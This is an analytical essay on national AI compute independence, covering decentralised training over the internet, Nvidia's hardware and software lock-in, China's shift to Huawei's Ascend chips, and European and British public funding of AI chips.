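In ordinary training, chips combine their results after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much less frequent. Every site starts with the same weights, trains alone on its own share of the data, often for hundreds of steps, and then sends the difference between its old and new weights. The system averages these differences, applies the average to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and starts again. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data.

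Suppose a model with 10 billion weights is trained for 100,000 steps. At 32 bits per weight, one full set of weight changes is 40 GB. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one exchange in which each site sends 40 GB and receives 40 GB takes about three hours.

| Exchange | Data each site sends | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4,000 TB | 34 years |
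| Every 500 steps | 8 TB | 25 days |
| Every 500 steps, with 8-bit numbers | 2 TB | 6 days |

Exchanging updates less often makes training less efficient, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging their changes gives a poorer update than computing one together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method's inventors found little loss of performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, and if the same pattern held up to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computing as one data centre. A group of allied countries with a national cluster each could tolerate losing a third, but needing six times as much would seriously handicap a network of volunteers.

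Each site also has to hold the whole model. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight itself, its recent adjustments and other working data. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 156 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs at every site. Pluralis Research, a start-up, avoids this by splitting the model's layers between sites and compressing the data sent between them. It has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way.

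### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was, as of March 2026, the largest training run over the internet. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join without permission. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each update. A validator checked a sample of the contributions to see whether each improved the model and whether the participant had trained on its assigned data.

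To compress its updates, each participant sends only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 and saves the rest to add to later rounds. Each of the 64 takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so the block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-weight model from the start-up Prime Intellect.

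Lidin and colleagues assume that each node can download at up to 500 megabits a second. At that speed, downloading updates of about 2 GB from each of the 19 other participants would take around ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. The figures are consistent if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. A participant would then need about 4 gigabits a second, which a university or company can buy but few homes have.

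The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6%, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, below Llama's 84.3%. Matching a model from 2023 is a success for the method, but it also shows that the method is far from the frontier. With 20 participants, the run needed at least 160 recent Nvidia GPUs, so it still depended on Nvidia even though it didn't need a large data centre.

Older and mixed hardware may be easier to use in future. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google version of the method that lets sites work at different speeds. If one site fails, the others carry on. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used this version to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre.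 The approach would be valuable to a coalition whose members own different generations of chip, although Google's test was small.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems and a program scores the attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so distant machines can do it separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect, which specialises in decentralised training, used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. It then chose a single cluster to train the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

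### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, and sees the shortage of computing power as the larger obstacle. At the end of 2025, the largest completed decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing power used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

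Epoch AI assessed whether such growth can last by looking at how much computing power other volunteer and paid networks have assembled. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the compute used to train models of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI hardware would be enough for a frontier training run. Epoch AI infers from these cases that today's decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

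The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous for judging decentralised training as a hedge, because Bitcoin pays its contributors directly and a national or volunteer model would have to find the money elsewhere. Even training runs at the low end of the range would matter to policy, partly because laws that rely on monitoring large data centres would miss them.

### Who gains from efficiency

The main objection to all these methods is that the owners of the most hardware can use them too. If a new design cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.6, developers with 800 GPUs and 800,000 GPUs both get 3.6 times as much from their chips, and the larger one can still do a thousand times as much training. The hyperscalers also have more engineers to apply the design and more spare chips to test it on.

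Frontier AI companies are already spreading their training across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so a company would not need to find that much electricity in one place. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to ignore training over the ordinary internet because they can afford something better, so any benefits would go mainly to smaller groups.

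A saving that only the followers adopted wouldn't let them keep up for long either. The cost of training a frontier model at least doubles each year, so that growth would cancel out a one-off gain of 3.6 times within two years.

A hedge doesn't have to keep up with the frontier. A government that wants a model to translate documents, answer staff questions and write routine software needs a fixed level of ability, and the computing required to reach that level keeps falling. Marin gained its factor of 3.6 over its own earlier recipe in about a year. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B less than three years later with a little over half the computing, despite its slow links. Both comparisons show training requirements falling, but they imply very different rates, and better training data explains part of the second, so neither is a safe basis for a budget. A government that only runs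 or adapts a published model needs far less computing, as the week of work behind SpikingBrain2.0 suggests.

It is a good reply for office work but a weaker one for security, where the ability a country needs depends on what its attackers can do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding from March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. A defensive model that was good enough at the start of those 18 months might not have been by the end. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a government can fix without a frontier model.

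## Why is it so hard to leave the dominant hardware?

Covenant-72B trained a large model without a giant data centre, but still needed Nvidia's GPUs. Several other chips already beat the GPU at particular jobs, so Nvidia's lead must rest on more than chip quality. Much of it comes from a chain of barriers. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips, so researchers favour ideas that run well on them, and models come to suit them. Customers then see little reason to try other chips, and a newcomer with few customers pays more for every chip it makes. While the newcomer works on these problems, Nvidia releases a better GPU. Nearly all of the few companies that have overcome these barriers had a guaranteed customer.

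### Software written for one company's chips

A researcher usually writes a model in a high-level language such as Python. Software libraries turn each step into calls to kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Programmers have been writing kernels for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, since 2007.

A kernel has to be tailored to its chip to run fast. To multiply two large matrices, it cuts them into tiles small enough for the chip's fastest memory, and loads the next tile while the arithmetic units work on the current one. If the tiles take up 200 kilobytes and a rival's chip has only 128 kilobytes of fast memory beside each unit, a programmer has to choose a new tile size, reorder the loading and perhaps divide the work differently. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay from Google's research division, Hooker (2020) points out that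 chips also differ in which operations their software supports.

Huawei had this problem for years with Ascend, its line of accelerators. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, developers had tuned the software that runs most large models to CUDA, and adapting it to Ascend took a long time and was slow to produce results.

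The cost of switching matters much more to small buyers. Suppose a rival's chips are 30% cheaper than Nvidia's, and moving a customer's software would take ten engineers one year, at $300,000 each. A ministry with a $10 million order would save $3 million on chips and spend all of it on engineers. A cloud company with a $1 billion order would save $300 million on chips and spend the same $3 million on engineers.

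### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Researchers had published backpropagation, the method for training them, by 1963 and then reinvented it twice, but deep networks took decades to win wide acceptance. Ordinary processors were poor at multiplying matrices because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel to memory. Researchers later found that GPUs, built for graphics, did this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

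Neural networks won that lottery, and chip designers now optimise for them, which makes it harder for the next unusual idea to succeed. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers concentrated on matrix multiplication. A researcher who tries such an idea is stuck with slow experiments and small models, and can't easily tell whether poor results come from the idea or the hardware.

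*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, even if diffusion would be better in the long run. Such neglect is a particular problem for analog chips, because in the experiments on flash-memory chips, a diffusion model tolerated the noise much better than a conventional one. A company selling analog hardware may therefore depend on a kind of model that few developers are trying to improve, because nearly all of them work on GPUs.

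The argument has limits. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and some ideas probably fail on their merits. A good enough idea can also succeed on hardware that doesn't suit it. Marin's mixture-of-experts design lost nearly half its theoretical gain on real chips but was still well worth using.

### Customers, volume and cost

A developer that commits thousands of chips to a months-long training run can lose a lot of money if the chips keep failing or give slightly wrong results, so it would prefer someone else to try them first. A new chip therefore needs a track record to win large customers, but it can only build one if large customers use it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this problem even at Huawei, which makes its own Pangu models but has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips.

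With few customers, each chip sold has to cover a large share of the design cost. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. That estimate is low for today's most advanced chips. For a more recent comparison, Fractile raised $720 million in November 2026, according to Harold, before it had sold any chips. Some of that money will pay for software, production and later designs, but investors will expect Fractile to earn all of it back.

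| Fixed cost | Per chip, if the company sells 10,000 | Per chip, if it sells 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3,000 | $30 |
| $80 million | $8,000 | $80 |
| $720 million | $72,000 | $720 |

At 10,000 units, the last figure is well above the price of an H100, and it excludes silicon and memory. At a million units it hardly matters. A large supplier could reach a million, but most start-ups can expect far fewer from their first product. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon, a much smaller company than Huawei, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

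A newcomer also has a harder time getting scarce factory capacity, because foundries and memory makers prefer customers that place large orders and commit early. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon and Huawei both rely on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for advanced wafers, and that smartphone chips compete for the same production lines. A start-up at TSMC has to compete with Nvidia, Google and Apple. If it gets fewer wafers or pays more for them, it sells fewer chips, so fewer programmers write software for those chips.

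### A moving target

A chip designer has to guess what customers will want years ahead. Development takes two to three years, and Hooker cites a rule of thumb that hardware pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. A design started in 2024 therefore has to suit the models that people will run from about 2027 to 2030. Designers respond by optimising for operations that are unlikely to disappear, above all matrix multiplication, where the GPU is already strong. A more specialised chip could improve on the GPU by much more, but it could also be obsolete by the time it ships, as Taalas's first chip nearly was.

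Nvidia's GPUs also keep improving while rivals try to catch up. The H200, which shipped in 2024, reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory. Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will read twice as much, 9.6 terabytes a second, according to CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026). But Nvidia's Rubin already reads about 22 terabytes a second, because its HBM4 memory runs faster than the standard speed. The 960DT will do 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which only matches the H100, a chip from 2022.

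Slow manufacturing makes it harder for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips take around eight months from the start of a wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. After finishing each design, Huawei therefore loses about another five months to Nvidia.

### Graphcore and Groq

Graphcore shows that capital and a clever design aren't enough to displace GPUs. The Bristol company raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a chip very unlike a GPU, with well over a thousand small cores that each had their own fast memory. Its second generation, announced in July 2020, had about 900 megabytes of this memory. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, holding that model in fast memory would have taken nearly 400 of Graphcore's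 chips. The chips could also use ordinary external memory, but it was much slower. Graphcore had designed them for much smaller models.

Graphcore also needed its own software, and it never sold enough to pay for all this. Its accounts for 2022 showed revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of about $205 million. SoftBank bought it in 2024. Harold reports that Graphcore is now receiving fresh investment, and argues that it has years of experience with silicon, software and customers that the new European start-ups lack.

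Groq got further because its chips, which keep a model's weights entirely in on-chip memory, generated text much faster than GPUs. Nvidia still got the technology, through a $20 billion licensing deal in December 2025. Groq's design was good for one part of the job, and Nvidia could use GPUs for the rest, sell the combination to existing customers and order the chips alongside its own. That was probably worth more than anything Groq could have done alone. But customers that bought Groq systems to reduce their dependence on Nvidia now depend on Nvidia for the next generation. A government that funds a start-up as a hedge faces the same risk, since success makes a takeover more likely.

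### China's forced switch

China is the largest test of these barriers, because American export controls cut its companies off from Nvidia's best chips and left them little choice but to try to leave. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein estimated 40% for 2025 and forecast 8% for 2026, with Huawei rising to about 50%. In a study of controls on ordinary processors, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had expected a similar shift, in which Chinese companies would switch early for fear of losing access, and the revenue would help domestic designers improve faster.

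The controls thus gave Huawei the customers that start-ups struggle to find, and their orders let it make chips in large volumes. In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The newer Ascend 950PR is now in mass production, and analysts cited by CFi.CN put this year's target at about 750,000. Huawei also now plans a new generation every year and has moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. At the event where it announced this schedule, Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

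Huawei has taken Nvidia's place in China, but its half of the market amounts to far less computing power than Nvidia could have supplied. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Part of the reason is that SMIC's factories get substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC's do. Shan and Patel add that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells several grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. But SMIC is expanding. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and forecast that this capacity would stop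 being the main limit on Ascend production.

Memory is the tighter limit. Huawei says it has developed its own HBM, which CFi.CN's analysts call a breakthrough, but designing a memory stack is much easier than making millions of them. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer produces HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei doesn't name the source of the memory it ships. According to an investigation by the technology news site The Information, relayed by Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*, Huawei told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. American rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China.

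One smuggling route exploits a gap in those rules, which classify a packaged chip by its processor and not by its memory. A smuggler designs a processor too weak for data-centre use, and packaging firms outside mainland China bond restricted memory to it. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs about $4,000. If a unit is a single 36 GB stack, the 288 GB in a 960DT would take eight units and cost about $32,000.

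The investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both Korean companies say they comply with the rules. The 960DT's published specification is consistent with the investigation's account, since eight of the best HBM3E stacks would provide about its advertised capacity and bandwidth, but it is equally consistent with Chinese copies of those stacks.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

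Huawei has made more progress on software than on memory, largely because of DeepSeek, one of China's leading model developers. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek couldn't otherwise get, and in return DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make them run well. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel, who tested the hardware, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

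On 1 December DeepSeek also published the software it uses to serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of commercial service. The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user's answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short largely because the system had already processed most of the input in earlier requests and cached the results. Even so, a large public service is running on Chinese accelerators at a speed that would satisfy users of Nvidia's chips.

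Training is at an earlier stage.

| Work | Model | Huawei chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ascend 950 | In commercial service |
| Post-training | DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion weights | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Announced in June 2026 |
| Full training | DeepSeek V5 | Ascend 950 | Planned for 2027 |

Post-training refines a model that has already learned from most of its data. According to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), the Shenzhen government says a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek's model. This is real progress, because the chips had to do the backward pass and keep their copies of the weights synchronized. But post-training normally takes far less computing than the main training run, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*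 (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. In September, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (ABC News, 2026) cited analysts who said that training in China often relied on American chips.

DeepSeek V5 will test how hard it is to leave the dominant hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says that DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek also seems to be closely involved in designing Huawei's later chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. If that continues, Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models will be designed to suit each other. China would then have its own hardware lottery, and other developers who adopted DeepSeek's model designs might find that they ran unusually well on Ascend chips.

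Few other countries could copy this. China has a huge home market, several strong model developers and a government willing to turn away better foreign chips. A mid-sized country that forced its companies onto a domestic accelerator would have to spread the design cost over a much smaller market, and its companies would fall behind foreign competitors that could still buy from Nvidia. Even China still seems to need Korean memory after years of effort and heavy spending.

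### Who has already left

The large American cloud companies have weakened Nvidia's hold without being forced to. Frontier developers use Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium for substantial work, and OpenAI's Jalapeño beat every competing chip in outside tests of inference. These companies avoid most of the barriers because they are their own customers. They need kernels only for the models they run, and they know roughly how many chips they will use. Their model developers can also tell the chip designers what future models will need, which makes the chips' requirements easier to predict.

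Inference is also much easier to move than training. A finished model uses a limited set of kernels, and engineers can check each ported kernel by comparing its output with the original's. They can switch over a few machines first and switch back if something goes wrong. In training, a small numerical error can build up over weeks and affect every machine in the cluster. DeepSeek started with inference on Huawei's chips and left full training until last.

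DeepSeek's inference software also runs on Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. An operator could run the same service on either kind of chip and change the mix if one supplier raised its prices or stopped selling. For a government that only wants to keep a stored model running, this is cheap and useful insurance, but it would still have to buy the chips from an American or Chinese company.

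### When AI writes the kernels

AI systems can now write kernels and translate them from one chip to another. The task suits them because a computer can check the results. It runs the old and new kernels on the same inputs and compares their outputs and speed. The AI system keeps trying until the new kernel is correct and fast. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, so the method works outside CUDA.

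This lowers the software barrier the most. In the earlier example, a ministry spent $3 million on engineers to save $3 million on chips. If AI cut the engineering bill to $300,000, the ministry would keep $2.7 million of the saving. Small buyers gain the most because moving software used to take up the largest share of their savings. Some engineering work remains because tests on sample inputs can miss rare faults, and someone still has to own enough of the new chips to run the tests.

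The hardware lottery should weaken too, because a researcher with an unusual model design could ask an AI system for a good kernel and find out within days whether the design deserves more work. But software can't add circuits to a chip, so an idea that fits badly with matrix multiplication will remain slow on a GPU. Catching up with dominant chips that keep improving also gets somewhat easier, because a newcomer can have its software ready when its first chips arrive. AI may also reduce the cost of chip design. In 2020, Hooker mentioned early experiments that used reinforcement learning to arrange a chip's circuits.

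Customers will still want to see a chip complete a long training run, and better software won't shorten the wait for wafers or HBM. Nvidia can also use the same tools to improve its own kernels. The companies that gain most will probably be those, such as AMD, that have good chips and a secure supply of memory but weaker software. A European start-up without volume or a memory contract would gain less. Huawei already has good software and would still be short of memory.

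## What are governments buying, and how independent does it make them?

Most national AI programmes still buy from American partners, as CNAS found, but several European governments have begun funding chips of their own. They give research grants, run shared test sites, buy shares in chip companies and promise to buy chips that don't exist yet. The money has produced hardware. In December 2026 a French and a Dutch company announced what they call Europe's first sovereign AI server. Its owner can run it without anyone's permission, but the companies need Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers to build more.

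### Grants and cheaper design

A research grant pays for work that private investors consider too risky or too slow. The European Processor Initiative, an EU programme, gave the French chip designer SiPearl its first funding in January 2020. SiPearl planned to release its first processor, Rhea1, in 2021 but didn't switch one on until May 2026. Bits&Chips' *Europe's first homegrown server CPU powers on after five-year delay* points out that Rhea1's memory and manufacturing process now lag behind those of AMD and Nvidia.

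A grant pays for effort whether or not the chip arrives on time, so officials need another way to judge success. The European Processor Initiative (2026) said in July that it had achieved its purpose of "helping to pave way towards strengthening Europe's technological sovereignty". Almost any programme that produced a chip would meet that standard. A newer EU project, DARE, funds three chips based on RISC-V, an open standard that designers can use without buying a licence from Arm. Axelera leads the work on the AI chip.

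Other schemes try to make chip design cheaper for everyone. Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026) reports on a new EU design platform, aimed at a part of the industry where European companies earn less than 1% of global revenue. Such platforms give start-ups shared access to design software and ready-made circuit blocks that they would struggle to afford alone, but most of that software comes from American companies.

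Germany and the Netherlands have also set up a €40 million challenge for AI chips. Jelle Prins, a co-founder of the Dutch agency NADI, compared using Nvidia's chips for inference to "doing your shopping with a truck", according to The Irish Times' *German and Dutch strategic innovation agencies to collaborate on AI chip design* (2026). By the 2019 estimate that Hooker cites, €40 million would pay for the development of one modest chip at most. Split among several teams, it could pay for prototypes that the teams use to raise the rest from private investors.

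### Britain's £1.1 billion

The UK AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 combines most of these instruments. The government values it at over £1.1 billion in public and private investment, made up of five items.

| Item | Amount | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip | £750 million | New chips lack a first customer |
| A venture fund for hardware companies | up to £150 million | Start-ups struggle to raise enough capital |
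| Prototypes, joint research and a test lab | £120 million | Companies can't afford to prove their designs |
| Bursaries, doctoral training and school outreach | £80 million | Britain has too few chip engineers |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million | Flaws in memory let attackers in |

Two-thirds of the money is for one computer, with £400 million going to specialised chips and £350 million to everything else, possibly including ordinary GPUs. The shortage of engineers may be harder to fix. The government expects the industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030, and the plan raises the number of undergraduate bursaries from 300 to 500 a year.

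A separate £500 million Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in British companies. In November, it and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, the London company that stacks memory on top of its processors. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), the investment was meant to reduce dependence on fragile overseas supply chains. CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested in Fractile.

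Owning shares in Fractile gives taxpayers part of the profit if it succeeds and helps it stay in Britain while it grows, but the company still depends on a foundry and a memory maker. A minority stake doesn't normally let a government veto a sale, though ministers can already do so under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They used the act in 2022 to make a Chinese-owned company sell a chip factory in Wales, but they let SoftBank buy Graphcore in 2024. Keeping a company British therefore depends more on whether ministers are willing to block a buyer than on whether the government owns a stake.

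### Promising to buy a chip before it exists

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. The company can show the contract to investors as evidence of future sales. In the pure form, the buyer pays nothing if the product fails. In the best-known example, donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease.

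Chips suit this arrangement less well than vaccines do, because the standard goes out of date. A vaccine that would have protected a child in 2009 would still have protected one in 2014. If a government fixes a chip's speed and price in 2026, it may have to buy a chip in 2028 that is worse than what Nvidia sells by then. It could instead require the chip to beat whatever is on the market at delivery, but then the start-up's sale would depend on how much Nvidia had improved its own chips, and investors would value the contract less.

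In June, Britain raised its commitment from £100 million to £150 million and expected to award it in the summer, but it did not announce the winners until 6 December. The UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) lists contracts worth £146.8 million for three British companies: Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light. Their hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, the state's computing service for researchers, and Fractile's founder expects the government's AI Security Institute to use it too. A further £250 million for specialised chips is due to follow.

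The three contracts are small by the industry's standards. Together they equal about two and a half hours of spending by the five American hyperscalers, which plan to spend about $80 million an hour in 2026. Fractile alone raised more than three times their combined value from investors in November. A public customer that runs real work on the chips and can report how they perform is probably worth more to the companies than the money. The contracts are therefore a sensible way to help new suppliers enter the market, but for now they add very little to the computing Britain could use in an emergency.

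The government now owns shares in Fractile and OLIX and is one of their first customers. If their chips turn out to be mediocre, officials will have to choose between rejecting the chips and protecting the state's investment. Independent testing would make that choice easier.

### ARIA's thousandfold target

ARIA does most of the testing through a programme called Scaling Compute, which it launched in 2024 to find out whether new hardware could make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes the programme's first 12 projects. Some looked for new ways to compute, such as using the noise and randomness that digital chips suppress. Others worked on faster links between chips, or on software that predicts the speed, power use and cost of a whole system before anyone builds it.

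The target is extreme because, by Amdahl's law, a system can meet it only if the parts that nobody improves make up no more than 0.1% of its original cost. ARIA therefore had to fund work on networks and software as well as new chips.

Commercial hardware also kept improving. By early 2025 ARIA was describing its goals as "moving targets", and it began continuously comparing its projects with the best systems on sale. Suppose a laboratory device is ten times cheaper to use than a GPU today but takes four years to become a product. If the cost of commercial computing halves every two years, the device will be only 2.5 times cheaper by then, and the company will still have to pay for software to be written.

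ARIA's main lesson so far is that tests of a single component can mislead. A chip that performs very well in a bench test may sit idle most of the time in a rack, waiting for data from memory, while a modest improvement in networking may speed up everything around it. In response, ARIA set up the Scaling Inference Lab, which plans to build a new experimental rack every six months. Each rack includes one unproven technology, and users run real AI models on it so that the lab can compare the whole system with commercial ones. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* lists four of these racks or clusters, each with a company as technical partner.

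- Quettaflop AI is trying to get useful inference from older and cheaper GPUs.
- Callosum assigns different parts of a job to different kinds of chip.
- Oriole Networks uses optical switches to connect chips.
- Lumai supplies its optical processor.

The work on older GPUs is the most relevant to a country that has lost access to new ones. It uses pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers between chips much as Pluralis splits them between sites. Each chip only has to send its results to the next one. For one token, these might be 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit link can carry in about 16 microseconds. Old chips with slow connections can therefore share a model too large for any one of them. But each token still has to go through every chip in turn, so this method is better for serving many users than for giving one user a fast answer.

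The case for the optical rack depends on the much bolder claim that Lumai's technology can cut a data centre's power use by 90%. For the same amount of work, this is possible only if the equipment the technology replaces uses at least 90% of the data centre's power. Data movement alone makes that unlikely in most data centres, so testing a complete rack is a good way to check the claim.

The lab has £75 million of public money, with £50 million from ARIA and £25 million from the government. Some reports have confused the figures because there are two sources and the government's contribution has changed. The June hardware plan committed at least £20 million, which ARIA's page attributes to the business department. The government raised this to £25 million on 8 December, according to its *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). The total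 excludes contributions from the partner companies, which have to match the support with money or technical work. ARIA puts Scaling Compute as a whole at nearly £100 million, so the lab now accounts for at least half of a programme that started with 12 research projects.

The lab is already running real workloads on British hardware, but ARIA's September account includes no measured reduction in cost. The change of direction still seems right, because a minister would have learned very little about what to buy from twelve separate laboratory results. A fair comparison between whole systems could save far more than £75 million if it stopped the government from buying the wrong chips for a supercomputer.

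### Inside the sovereign server

SiPearl and Axelera announced their server on 3 December 2026. It combines SiPearl's Rhea1, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that runs the operating system and prepares the data, with four of Axelera's Europa accelerators, which run the AI models. The companies promised the first deliveries within days and wider sales in 2027, but they have not published a price. Governments are again among the early customers, since Italy's IT4LIA supercomputer will use the same pairing in its inference section.

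The design is mostly European. SiPearl employs about 200 people in France, Spain and Italy, and Design & Reuse reports that the company runs its own data centres for chip design in northern France. Peddie notes that both companies keep control of the design, future products and customer support in Europe, under European law. Both have European public shareholders, including the EU's innovation fund.

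But some of the design came from elsewhere. Rhea1's 80 processor cores are Arm's Neoverse V1. For an earlier, 72-core version, SiPearl hired Open-Silicon Research, an Indian contractor, to lay out the circuits and connect the memory, as Tom's Hardware's *SiPearl's 72-Core Rhea HPC SoC to Be Made Using TSMC's N6 Node* reports. Europa uses RISC-V for some of its cores, so those cores need no Arm licence, but the circuits that carry data around the chip use a design licensed from Arteris, a Californian company (Arteris, 2025).

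Both companies have also relied on outside design software. insideHPC's *SiPearl Says Rhea Exascale Chip Has Entered Accelerated Simulation Phase* (2021) reports that SiPearl checked Rhea with a Siemens emulator, a machine that imitates a chip before it is manufactured. Siemens is German, but it bought much of its chip-design business from an American company. Axelera used simulation software from Ansys, also an American company, for Europa's predecessor, Metis (Ansys, 2023), and presumably still needs such tools. In May 2025 the US government told the leading suppliers of design software, including Siemens, to stop selling to China without a licence, but it withdrew the order about five weeks later.

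TSMC makes Rhea1 in Taiwan, on a process from its 7-nanometre generation. The Korean company Samsung makes Europa, and one of its executives confirms on Axelera's product page that the chip uses a 5-nanometre process. SiPearl also chose Samsung to supply the HBM for the Rhea series (SiPearl, 2024). Axelera's page doesn't list a supplier for Europa's ordinary memory, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply.

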